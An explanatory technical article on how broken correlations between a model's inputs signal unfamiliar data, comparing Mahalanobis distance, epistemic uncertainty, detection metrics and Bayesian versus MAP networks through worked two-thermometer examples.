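# Broken correlations between inputs as a sign of unfamiliar data and rising model uncertainty

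## Correlated inputs, unfamiliar inputs and measures of detection

A correlation break is a change in how a model's inputs vary together, even though each input may keep the same range and distribution as before. Many of the regularities a machine-learning model learns from its training data involve several inputs. For example, two sensors on one machine rise and fall together, and photographs of boats mostly have blue backgrounds. Such a regularity can fail after deployment, when someone moves a sensor, a software update swaps two data channels, or a boat appears in a car park. A model that depended on the regularity may then give wrong answers, and the break is also a sign that the input comes from conditions the training data did not cover. Engineers can check whether the model's own uncertainty rises, or measure directly how far an input departs from the training pattern, but the two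 tests often disagree.

### Two thermometers in one room

Suppose a model receives readings from two thermometers, A and B, in the same room. We standardise each reading by subtracting that thermometer's average over the training period and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0 is an average reading and 1 is one standard deviation above average. We also assume that both sets of readings follow a normal distribution and that their correlation is 0.99.

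In the pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1), all four numbers are equally ordinary when checked one at a time, because a reading at least one standard deviation from average, in either direction, occurs about a third of the time. But (1, −1) means a warm reading on A and a cool one on B, which almost never happened in training.

The marginal distribution of a reading is its distribution when the other thermometer is ignored. The joint distribution gives the probability of each pair of readings. The two marginals do not determine the joint distribution. If the readings were independent, the joint distribution would be the product of the marginals, and (1, −1) would be as likely as (1, 1). *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) uses this standard definition of independence in studying uncertainty in models that learn shortcuts.

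Covariance, the average product of two variables' deviations from their means, measures how the variables vary together, which the marginals do not show. For standardised readings it equals the correlation, here 0.99. The variance of the difference A − B is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.14, while the sum A + B has a standard deviation of almost 2. The difference is a low-variance direction, meaning a combination of inputs that hardly varied in training. The pair (1, 1) has a difference of 0 and a sum about one standard deviation from average, whereas (1, −1) has a difference of 2, about 14 standard deviations from average. Mahalanobis distance extends this comparison to any number of inputs by scaling each direction by how much the training data varied along it.

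Such a break is easy to create. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors that monitor a trained control agent, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) take some of the observed variables in a recorded run and shuffle each one's values across time. They liken the result to cross-talk between sensors, or to a software defect that mixes up which reading belongs to which signal. Each variable keeps the same values, but shuffling changes which values occur together. Shuffling the thermometer readings in this way would reduce their correlation to about zero and raise the variance of their difference from 0.02 to 2, while leaving both histograms unchanged. Shuffling also destroys the smooth course of each variable over time, so a detector can succeed on such data by detecting jumpy readings.

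### Novelty of range and novelty of combination

A reading of 6 on thermometer A would be a novelty of range, whatever B showed, while the pair (1, −1) is a novelty of combination. Ecologists needed this distinction early because they use climate data from one region to fit models of where a species can live, then project those models onto other regions. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) built a tool to distinguish the two kinds of novelty and tried it on *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub. On the global map, 10,785 points lay within the reference range of every climate variable, but 6,617 of them (61 percent) had distorted correlations that a check of ranges alone would have missed.

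The same problem arises in medicine, where doctors usually compare each laboratory result with its own healthy range. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated two related blood measures, ferritin and transferrin saturation, and compared separate ranges with a joint test based on Mahalanobis distance. At a correlation of 0.3, flagging anyone with either result out of range caught 87 percent of the people whom the joint test flagged. At 0.8 it caught only 68 percent. The joint test was the standard for comparison and everyone came from one simulated reference population, so these figures measure agreement between the two rules, not diagnostic accuracy. As one would expect, though, checking each result separately misses more when the correlation is stronger. Separate checks also flag some cases that a joint test would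 not. In the thermometer pair (2.1, 2.1), each reading falls outside its own 95 percent range, but the pair lies inside the joint 95 percent range.

*OoD-Bench* (2021) makes a roughly similar distinction in machine learning between diversity shift, where new data occupy regions that the old data did not, and correlation shift, where the same region has different probabilities. The match is imperfect because a broken correlation can also put data in a new region. If two thermometers had always agreed in training, a disagreeing pair of readings would lie in a new region of the joint distribution even though each reading was in a familiar range.

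### Correlations between inputs and correlations with the label

Suppose the label, the answer a model has to predict, is whether the heating is on, and the thermostat takes its temperature from thermometer A. Thermometer B has no influence on the heating, but because it tracks A, it predicts the label almost as well as A does in training. B is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in training but does not determine it.

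If someone moves B into the hallway, B is no longer correlated with A or with the label. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study the general form of this structure in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They assume that the label depends only on a core feature, such as a boat, and that a spurious feature, such as the boat's blue background, carries information about the label only through its correlation with the core feature. To measure how far a model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an independently chosen object, keep the background, and compute the covariance between the model's new output and the old label. These test inputs break the correlation between object and background, since each part is drawn from its own marginal distribution.

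How much such a break harms predictions depends on the model. A model that uses only A is unaffected when B changes. For linear regression, Bombari and Mondelli prove that a model trained without a penalty on large weights does not rely on the spurious feature, on average over the label noise. Adding a penalty can introduce some reliance, and at the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on familiar data, the reliance is positive and still increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty for accuracy on familiar data can therefore make a model more vulnerable to a later break.

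The relationship between the inputs and the label can also change while the inputs remain correlated with each other. If a tenant turns the thermostat up by three degrees, A and B still agree, but both now relate differently to the heating. No test that examines only the inputs can detect this change.

### An unsure model and an unusual input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide the shifts behind such inputs into covariate shifts, which leave the correct label unchanged, and semantic shifts, which introduce classes the model has never seen. Moving B is a covariate shift. An unfamiliar object on a familiar background, which *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls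 a spurious OOD input, is a semantic shift. A single odd reading can be evidence that an input is OOD but not proof, because rare inputs also occur in the training distribution.

Uncertainty concerns the model's answer and can be measured by confidence or entropy. Confidence is the highest class probability that a classifier assigns to an input. Entropy is calculated from all the class probabilities by multiplying each one by its negative logarithm and adding the results. With two classes and base-2 logarithms, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99/1 prediction has 0.08 bits.

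Researchers commonly split this uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data could reduce. Both are usually calculated from the predictions of a set of plausible models. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. If two models both give a 50 percent probability that the heating is on, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model gives 100 percent and the other gives 0 percent, the average is still 50 percent and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. In practice, people often estimate the epistemic part by training several models separately and measuring how much their predictions differ, which is called ensemble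 disagreement.

The phrase "more data could reduce" does not specify which data, and this matters for correlated inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all training examples come from one place, where labels are coin flips, while the labels at a second place all equal one hidden bit. A model then has a full bit of epistemic uncertainty about the second place. No number of examples from the first place lowers it, but one example from the second removes it. Two thermometers that always agreed exactly would present the same problem. A million more agreeing readings could not show which one the thermostat follows, but a single labelled reading taken when they were well apart might. At a correlation of 0.99, small gaps do occur and carry a little information. In a variant where a small fraction of the training examples comes from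 the second place, Young shows that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction.

A model can be unsure about an ordinary input and confident about an unusual one. Suppose the thermostat switches at 0. Then (0, 0) is the most ordinary pair, but any sensible model should be unsure about it. A model that uses only A will be as confident about the unusual pair (1, −1) as about (1, 1). Li and colleagues use "label uncertainty" for how unsure the model is and "OOD uncertainty" for how unusual the input is, and they find both kinds of mismatch in real classifiers. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show objects from several classes, and models are rightly uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues compared these with images from outside ImageNet's classes, the outside image had the higher uncertainty score in only about 60 percent of random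 pairings. For images of striped textures, which ImageNet models have no class for, the uncertainty was indistinguishable from that on normal images.

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD, because with unlimited training data the set of plausible models shrinks to one and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist. The premise fails in Young's construction and for perfectly correlated inputs, where the uncertainty never vanishes. The conclusion still holds, because the thermometer model that reads only A can be confident about an unusual pair even with limited data.

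Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that researchers have variously defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of information, variance or data density. Under a density-based definition, an unusual input counts as uncertain whatever the model predicts.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. For the thermometers, the score can be the size of the gap between the two readings. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random normal one. If three normal pairs have gaps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and two broken pairs have gaps of 0.15 and 1.4, there are six comparisons between a broken pair and a normal one. The gap of 1.4 is larger than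 all three normal gaps and the gap of 0.15 is larger than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC does not require a choice of threshold, but a working alarm does. FPR95 is an error rate at a threshold set by a 95 percent target, and two opposite versions are in use. One sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of normal inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. The other sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95 percent of OOD inputs, then measures the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags.

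The two can differ widely. Suppose the thermometers' correlation falls from 0.99 to zero. The gap score then has an AUROC of 0.94. Accepting 95 percent of normal pairs puts the threshold at a gap of 0.28, and 16 percent of broken pairs fall below it because two unrelated readings sometimes agree by chance. Catching 95 percent of broken pairs requires a threshold of 0.09, which flags 53 percent of normal pairs. The FPR95 is therefore either 16 or 53 percent, depending on whether the 95 percent refers to normal or broken pairs.

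Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, traced the problem to a disagreement over which class counts as "positive", and found that two prominent works reported different metrics under the same name. The disagreement does not affect AUROC, which stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score is reversed. Papers from 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs accepted as normal, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) and Mittag and colleagues count normal inputs flagged as OOD. A paper's stated positive class does not reliably show which metric it uses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive but fixes its threshold at 95 percent of normal inputs classified correctly.

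Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 percent of normal inputs. At that threshold, common uncertainty scores also accept more than 60 percent of OOD images on average across 14 image models. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they accept over 95 percent of the examples from SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the model's confident answers may have been correct.

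An operator's workload depends on how common OOD inputs are, which neither number reflects. *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. If one thermometer pair in a thousand is broken, the threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal pairs produces about sixty false alarms for every broken pair it catches, even though the AUROC is still 0.94.

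## Why disagreement between correlated inputs can lower confidence

A classifier that is confident about the pair (1, 1) may be unsure about (1, −1) because it uses both thermometers, and the warm and cool readings push its answer in opposite directions. This cancellation can happen in a single model with fixed weights. The classifier may also be unsure because the training data left open how much each thermometer matters, since two readings that rise and fall together give little evidence about which one to follow. This uncertainty about the weights is separate from the cancellation and usually shrinks with more training data.

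### Cancellation between two cues

Suppose a logistic classifier gives the probability that the heating is off, which is likely when the room is warm. It multiplies each standardised reading by a weight and adds the results to get the logit, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), turns into a probability. With weights (2, 2), the pair (1, 1) has a logit of 2 + 2 = 4 and a probability of 0.98. The pair (1, −1) has a logit of 2 − 2 = 0 and a probability of 0.5, the lowest confidence a two-class model can have.

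Now change the weights to (3.9, 0.1). The pair (1, 1) still has a logit of 4, but (1, −1) has a logit of 3.8, and the probability stays at 0.98. The training data barely distinguish these two models. To see why, write the logit in terms of the sum and the difference of the readings:

logit = ½(w_A + w_B)(A + B) + ½(w_A − w_B)(A − B)

Both pairs of weights add up to 4, so the first term is 2(A + B) in both models. The second term is zero for weights (2, 2) and 1.9(A − B) for weights (3.9, 0.1). In training, A − B has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the second term typically shifts the logit by about 0.27, which is small compared with the logit's standard deviation of about 4. If the thermometers agreed exactly, the two models would give identical answers on every training example. At (1, −1), A − B is 2, so the second term contributes 3.8.

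Any weights that add up to 4 treat (1, 1) alike, but they can give almost any answer at (1, −1):

| Weights on A and B | Probability "off" at (1, 1) | Probability "off" at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3.9 and 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 and −1 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 and 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With weights (5, −1), the classifier is more confident about the conflicting pair than about the ordinary one. With weights (0.1, 3.9), it is 98 percent confident in the opposite answer for the conflicting pair, which is wrong if the thermostat follows A.

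A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours (2, 2), where the sum is 8, over (3.9, 0.1), where it is 15.2. This fits Bombari and Mondelli's result that a penalty can make a regression rely on a spurious feature. That reliance makes the model vulnerable to a break in the correlation, but it also lowers the model's confidence when the break happens. Neural networks often spread the weight less evenly and can depend almost entirely on one cue.

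Even with equal weights, low confidence is a poor detector of disagreement. The logit is then 2(A + B), which does not depend on the gap between the readings. Confidence falls to 50 percent at (1, −1) only because the sum is zero, and it is also 50 percent at (0, 0), where the readings agree. The pair (2.5, −0.5) has a larger gap, 3 instead of 2, yet its logit is 4 and the classifier is 98 percent confident. If the correlation falls from 0.99 to zero, low confidence detects the broken pairs with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for the gap itself. No other fixed weights do better than 0.61, and the weights (3.9, 0.1) reach only 0.51, about the same as chance.

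A probability of 0.5 is correct if the thermostat averages the two readings, because (1, −1) is then a borderline case. If the thermostat follows A alone, the drop in confidence is accidental, though still useful.

### Different weights with the same fit

Suppose instead that, after training, the weights (3.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 3.9) are equally plausible. At (1, 1) both models give 0.98, and so does their average. At (1, −1) one gives 0.98 and the other 0.02, so their average is 0.5. The single model with weights (2, 2) also gives 0.5 there, but all of its 1 bit of entropy is aleatoric. The averaged prediction also has 1 bit of entropy, of which only 0.15 bits are aleatoric and 0.85 are epistemic.

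Regression courses teach this ambiguity with simpler examples. Huang's *Multicollinearity* uses a model whose inputs are the numbers of undergraduates, graduate students and total students. Since the total is the sum of the other two, adding its coefficient to each of theirs and then setting it to zero leaves every prediction unchanged. *Collinearity*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, fits the same response with each pair of three exactly dependent variables. All three models have the same fitted values, but one variable's coefficient is 1.02 in one model and −0.95 in another.

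Considering only two equally plausible models is a simplification. Bayesian linear regression assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, and a short formula then gives the uncertainty at any input.

### Predictive variance in Bayesian linear regression

The model now predicts a number, such as the boiler's power draw, as w_A·A + w_B·B plus random noise with variance σ². Before training, each weight has a standard normal distribution, called the prior. Training combines the prior with the training data to give the weights a new distribution, called the posterior. Rasmussen and Williams derive the posterior for a general normal prior in the textbook chapter *Regression*, and the derivation takes only a few steps with a standard normal prior.

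Write x for the vector of readings and w for the vector of weights. The logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant, the sum of two terms:

−½ wᵀw − (1/2σ²) Σ (y − wᵀx)²

The first term comes from the prior, and the second adds up the squared errors over the n training examples. Both are quadratic in w, so the posterior is a normal distribution. Collecting the quadratic terms gives its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance matrix:

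P = I + (n/σ²) S

Here I is the identity matrix and S is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs. For standardised readings, S is their covariance matrix. The noise-free prediction at a new input x is wᵀx, so its variance, called the epistemic variance, is xᵀP⁻¹x. A new measurement also contains noise, which adds the aleatoric variance σ².

The formula becomes easier to interpret when split by the eigenvectors of S. These are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, along which the training inputs are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction vᵢ. P has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 + nλᵢ/σ². Therefore

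epistemic variance at x = Σᵢ (vᵢ·x)² / (1 + nλᵢ/σ²)

Each numerator is the square of the new input's distance along one direction. In the denominator, the 1 comes from the prior and nλᵢ/σ² measures the evidence from training. This evidence grows with the number of examples and with how much they varied along that direction. A low-variance direction has a small λᵢ, so each example adds little evidence about it.

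For the thermometers, the sum direction (1, 1)/√2 has an eigenvalue of 1.99 and the difference direction (1, −1)/√2 has an eigenvalue of 0.01. With 100 training examples and a noise variance of 1, the denominators are 1 + 199 = 200 and 1 + 1 = 2. The pair (1, 1) lies along the sum direction at a squared distance of 2, so its epistemic variance is 2/200 = 0.01. The pair (1, −1) lies at the same distance along the difference direction, so its epistemic variance is 2/2 = 1.0. Both pairs had a prior variance of 2, which training reduced by 99.5 percent at (1, 1) and by half at (1, −1).

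The prediction is w_A + w_B at (1, 1) and w_A − w_B at (1, −1). Training examples in which the readings nearly agree constrain the sum of the weights to a standard deviation of 0.1 but the difference only to a standard deviation of 1, so the prediction at (1, −1) is less certain.

You cannot tell from a high epistemic variance what kind of novelty caused it. As Rasmussen and Williams note, predictive uncertainty in a linear model grows with the size of the input. The inputs in the pair (10, 10) agree as usual but lie far outside the training range, and the epistemic variance there is 200/200 = 1.0, the same as at (1, −1). The formula does not include the training outputs, so for a given noise variance and prior, the epistemic variance depends only on the inputs. It does not change when the tenant turns up the thermostat by three degrees.

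The MAP (maximum a posteriori) solution is the single most probable setting of the weights. In this model it equals the posterior mean, and regression with a penalty on squared weights finds the same solution. Keeping only the MAP solution gives the same central prediction as the full posterior but loses the variance. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the MAP prediction and the Bayesian average agree in linear models but can differ in neural networks.

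If the thermometers always agreed exactly, the data would determine only the sum of the weights, and the most probable weights under this prior would be equal. A classifier trained with the same prior would therefore learn weights like (2, 2). At (1, −1) the two inputs' contributions would cancel, so the classifier's confidence would fall even though it did not represent uncertainty about the weights.

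### The effect of sample size

With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the denominator for the difference direction rises from 2 to 101, and the epistemic variance at (1, −1) falls to about 0.02. The pair is as unusual as before, with a gap still 14 standard deviations from average, but the model now has enough examples of small gaps to estimate their effect.

| Training data | Epistemic variance at (1, 1) | Epistemic variance at (1, −1) |
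|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 100 examples, correlation 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 examples, correlation 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 examples, exact agreement | 0.0001 | 2 |

An operator watching the model's error bars would see an even smaller difference. With the noise included, the standard deviation of a new measurement is 41 percent larger at (1, −1) than at (1, 1) after 100 examples, but only 1 percent larger after 10,000.

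When the thermometers agree exactly in training, the difference direction has an eigenvalue of zero, so its denominator stays at 1 for any number of examples. The variance at (1, −1) therefore stays at its prior value of 2. In Young's general formula for noise-free data, the remaining variance is the prior variance of the weights times the squared length of the part of the input that is perpendicular to every training input. For (1, −1), that squared length is 2.

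Epistemic uncertainty therefore measures how little evidence the model has for its answer, not how strange the input is. In large samples the two are closely related, because as long as every direction varies at least a little in training, the epistemic variance is approximately

(σ²/n) × (squared Mahalanobis distance)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input is. It is 200 for (1, −1) and about 1 for (1, 1), regardless of the number of training examples. Multiplying it by σ²/n gives the variance in the model's prediction that comes from having limited training data.

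This distinction matters when deciding what data to collect. Suppose the model has seen 100 ordinary examples and an engineer adds one labelled reading at (1, −1). The denominator for the difference direction rises from 2 to 4, which halves the variance there to 0.5. It would take 200 more ordinary examples to achieve the same reduction. If the inputs agreed exactly in the ordinary examples, the reading at (1, −1) would cut the variance from 2 to 0.67. Young criticises systems that report a single number for epistemic uncertainty because users can't tell from it whether to collect more data or different data.

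Li and colleagues used images to test how sample size affects OOD detection. They trained one more layer on features from an ImageNet-trained network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the posterior over that layer's weights with a normal distribution. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of the MAP solution. They conclude that ensembles and Bayesian methods are least suited to OOD detection when familiar data are plentiful.

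The thermometer regression suggests that more data need not worsen a detector that uses only epistemic variance. More data reduce this variance everywhere but preserve the ranking, and AUROC depends only on ranking. The variance at (1, −1) is 100 times that at (1, 1) after 100 examples, and 197 times after 10,000. However, an alarm with a fixed threshold of 0.1 would catch (1, −1) after 100 examples and miss it after 10,000. Classifier confidence also reflects aleatoric uncertainty, so once the epistemic part is small, ordinary ambiguous inputs can easily rank as more uncertain than unusual ones.

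According to *probly* (2026), researchers commonly use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. They compute the uncertainty for familiar images and for images from other collections, then report the AUROC, because a model should have more epistemic uncertainty about data from a distribution it has never seen. That holds in the thermometer example, but the correct epistemic uncertainty at (1, −1) can be anywhere from almost 0 to 2. A method could therefore earn a high AUROC by ranking inputs well while getting the amount of uncertainty badly wrong.

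### Collinearity and hidden extrapolation

Statisticians knew of this problem long before neural networks. They call it collinearity, meaning that some inputs are nearly linear combinations of others. An online course chapter also titled *Multicollinearity* shows that the variances of the fitted coefficients add up to σ² times the sum of 1/λ, where each λ here is an eigenvalue of XᵀX, the sum of xxᵀ over the training examples. For 100 thermometer readings these eigenvalues are 199 and 1, so almost all the variance comes from the difference direction. Each weight has 50 times the variance it would have if the thermometers were uncorrelated. By the chapter's rules of thumb, a factor above 3, 5 or 10 is a warning sign. The chapter also notes that a model with poorly estimated coefficients can still predict well where the collinearity approximately holds.

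Mandel (1982), in *Use of the Singular Value Decomposition in Regression Analysis*, explains geometrically why predictions fail when inputs depart from their correlation in the training data. With two inputs, the regression fits a plane above a plot of the input values. If all the training points lie on one line in that plot, the data fix the plane's height along the line but not its tilt around it. In Mandel's example, the line is x₃ = 15 − 0.75x₂. The model can make a prediction at x₂ = 15, x₃ = 3.75, which is on the line, but has no unique prediction at x₂ = 20, x₃ = 3.75, which is off it, even though each value is well within the range of the data.

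Mandel's original eight points lie only approximately on a line, so the plane has a definite but poorly determined tilt. Applying Mandel's formula to those points gives a prediction variance of about 1σ² at (15, 3.75) and about 31σ² at (20, 3.75). Mandel works through another point, (23, −6), where the variance is 12.70σ². Leaving out the poorly determined direction reduces this to 0.798σ², but the prediction may then have a bias whose size can hardly be estimated from the data. Mandel also warns that such data can be used to check the linear model only close to the line.

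That warning applies to the variance of 0.02 at (1, −1). Among 10,000 training pairs, the largest gap between the thermometer readings would typically be about 0.55. The model estimates a slope from gaps of that size or smaller and extends it to a gap of 2. If the true relationship curves between 0.55 and 2, the prediction can be far off while the reported variance remains small.

Textbooks use the term "hidden extrapolation" for prediction at a new combination of ordinary values. The usual test uses leverage, xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Leverage times the noise variance is the variance of an ordinary regression prediction, which is the epistemic variance without the prior's contribution. *Outliers and Influential Observations*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies this test to a model that predicts women's body fat from triceps and midarm measurements. A woman with values of 19.5 and 29 has a leverage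 of 0.175, within the range of the training cases. Values of 14 and 30 give a leverage of 0.504, higher than that of any woman in the training data.

The course notes *Leverage* call a new input an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest in the training set. In their data on ten wooden beams, denser beams tend to have lower moisture content, but beam 4 is low in both. Neither of its values is the lowest in the data, yet it has the largest leverage, 0.60. Because beam 4 sets the maximum, the rule would fail to flag a new beam exactly like it. When the notes add the square of moisture content to the model, beam 1 has the highest leverage instead, so what counts as unusual also depends on the terms in the model.

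Leverage itself shows how much evidence supports a prediction. Comparing it with the leverage of the training examples removes the effect of sample size and shows how unusual the input is. For the thermometers, (1, −1) has a leverage of 2 with 100 examples and 0.02 with 10,000. The average training leverage, which is the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples, falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, so the odd pair has 100 times the average in both cases. JMP's software uses such comparisons to flag predictions. *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* describes one criterion that by default flags a prediction with more than three times the average leverage, and another that flags any prediction with leverage above the training maximum.

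### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process extends this analysis to curved relationships. It places a probability distribution directly on functions, so the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A covariance function specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are related. Bayesian linear regression is a special case, in which a slope learned from small gaps applies equally to large ones. Another common covariance function, the squared exponential, makes the relationship weaken with distance at a rate set by a length-scale, which is roughly how far an input has to move before the function can change much.

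Rasmussen and Williams show that with this covariance function, the error bars widen away from the training points until they return to their prior width. Suppose the thermometers always agree exactly, the prior variance of the function is 1, and there are unlimited noise-free examples along the line A = B. The nearest training point to (1, −1) is (0, 0), which is √2 away. With a length-scale of 1, the covariance between the function's values at the two points is e^(−1) = 0.37. The remaining variance at (1, −1) is 1 − 0.37² = 0.86, and no further data on the line can reduce it.

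This figure depends largely on the length-scale. With a length-scale of 3 the remaining variance is 0.20, and with 0.3 it is almost exactly 1. People often choose length-scales by how well they explain the training data. But if the thermometers never disagreed, the training data contain no direct evidence about how quickly the output changes as their readings diverge. The uncertainty at (1, −1) then depends on the assumption that a length-scale fitted to readings that rose and fell together also applies when they differ.

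More data can slightly increase epistemic uncertainty. Young constructs two Gaussian processes that are identical on the training range, from −3 to 3, but vary by different amounts outside it. The epistemic uncertainty at 4 is the information that an observation there would give about which process is right. It rises from 0.0115 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. The extra points cannot show which process is right, but they make each one's prediction at 4 more precise, so an observation there would better distinguish the two.

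A Gaussian process's variance can also fail to rise at all when inputs disagree. Many models use a separate length-scale for each input, as Rasmussen and Williams do for the 21 inputs in their robot-arm example. If thermometer A explains the output by itself, the fitted length-scale for B may become very long. The model then treats (1, −1) almost exactly like (1, 1) and gives both the same small variance.

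## Bayesian networks, single networks and ensembles when a dependency breaks

In linear regression, the full posterior and the MAP solution give the same central prediction, but in a neural network their predictions can differ. Izmailov and colleagues show that when a linear relation between inputs held throughout training but no longer holds, averaging over the posterior can make a network far less accurate, while the MAP solution's output barely changes. This makes it harder to use uncertainty as a warning, because the more accurate model's output gives less indication that the relation has broken.

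### Pixels that are always black

MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Many pixels near the edges are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel's value by its own weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A pixel that is always 0 adds nothing to the total whatever its weight, so the training data contain no information about that weight.

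A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many networks sampled from the posterior over its weights. The prior is usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. A dead pixel is zero in every training image, so its weight doesn't affect the fit to the data. The posterior for that weight therefore equals the prior, and each sampled network draws the weight at random from it. The MAP solution sets the weight to 0, where the prior density is highest.

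This difference has an effect only when the dead pixels take nonzero values. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.1, as in several of the paper's experiments, and noise raises 100 dead pixels to a value of 1. The summed input to a first-layer neuron then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1, and the shift is different in every sampled network. In the MAP network, the noise in these pixels causes no shift.

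The random shifts would cancel in the average if the model were linear, but the usual nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with 0. If a neuron's total is 1 and two sampled networks shift it by +3 and −3, the outputs are 4 and 0, which average 2 instead of 1. Izmailov and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that once a formerly dead input is large enough, the class a sampled network predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image.

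### Any exact linear relation

Proposition 2 in the paper extends this to any exact linear relation. Suppose every training input satisfies

c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m = c₀

for some constants, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose also that the first-layer weights and biases have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance α². For each first-layer neuron, take the matching combination of its weights and bias:

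w_c = c₁w₁ + … + c_m w_m − c₀b

The posterior of w_c is the same normal distribution as its prior, while the MAP solution sets w_c to 0. In a ReLU network, the prediction averaged over the posterior therefore depends on how far a new input departs from the relation, but the MAP prediction does not.

The proof treats the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, then rotates the coordinates so that one axis points along the constants. Every training example has a value of 0 on that axis, just as it would on a dead pixel. The rotation does not change the prior, because the prior is a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction.

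Two thermometers that always agreed exactly had readings A and B that satisfied A − B = 0. The MAP solution gives A and B equal weights in each first-layer neuron, so the network depends only on A + B and gives (2, 0) the same output as (1, 1), with the same confidence. In the Bayesian network, the difference between the two weights, w_A − w_B, varies from sample to sample, so sampled networks that agree at (1, 1) can disagree at (2, 0).

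Convolutional networks apply the same small filter to every patch of an image, so they depend on the relations among pixels within a patch. Moving a digit sideways lights up pixels that were always black, but the patches look the same. Random noise breaks the relations within patches. Consistent with this, Izmailov and colleagues found that convolutional Bayesian networks were robust to translation but vulnerable to noise.

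### Accuracy after the break

Testing the theory requires samples close to the true posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces them by simulating a particle moving over the posterior's surface, and given enough time its samples follow the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used the full training set for every step and took thousands of steps per sample, which limited them to small networks. They used one network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and another with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They compared the Bayesian average with a single MAP solution and with an ensemble of ten networks.

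In an earlier study, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on a larger, 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The run used 512 specialised chips and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The Bayesian average was more accurate than the MAP solution by over 5 percentage points on clean test images, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right only 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for MAP.

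The small networks show the same pattern, though not for every corruption. These are accuracies for the fully connected network on MNIST:

| Test images | HMC average | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.2% | 70.6% |
| Brightness | 22.3% | 50.6% |
| Stripe | 34.8% | 34.1% |

Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation more directly using the principal components of the training images, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary independently. They added noise only along the 50 components with the lowest variance, then only along the 50 with the highest. Noise along the low-variance components badly hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP solution. With noise along the high-variance components, the two were about equally robust. As the theory predicts, the sampled weights along the low-variance components had almost exactly the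 same spread as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to 0.

Other work supports the finding that HMC networks are fragile. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) tested a sampler that needs less computation and makes predictions similar to HMC's, and it too lost the most accuracy on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that separate HMC runs on the 20-layer network differed by up to 8 percentage points on some corruptions. The samples may therefore not represent the full posterior, although a gap of 25 points is much larger than 8.

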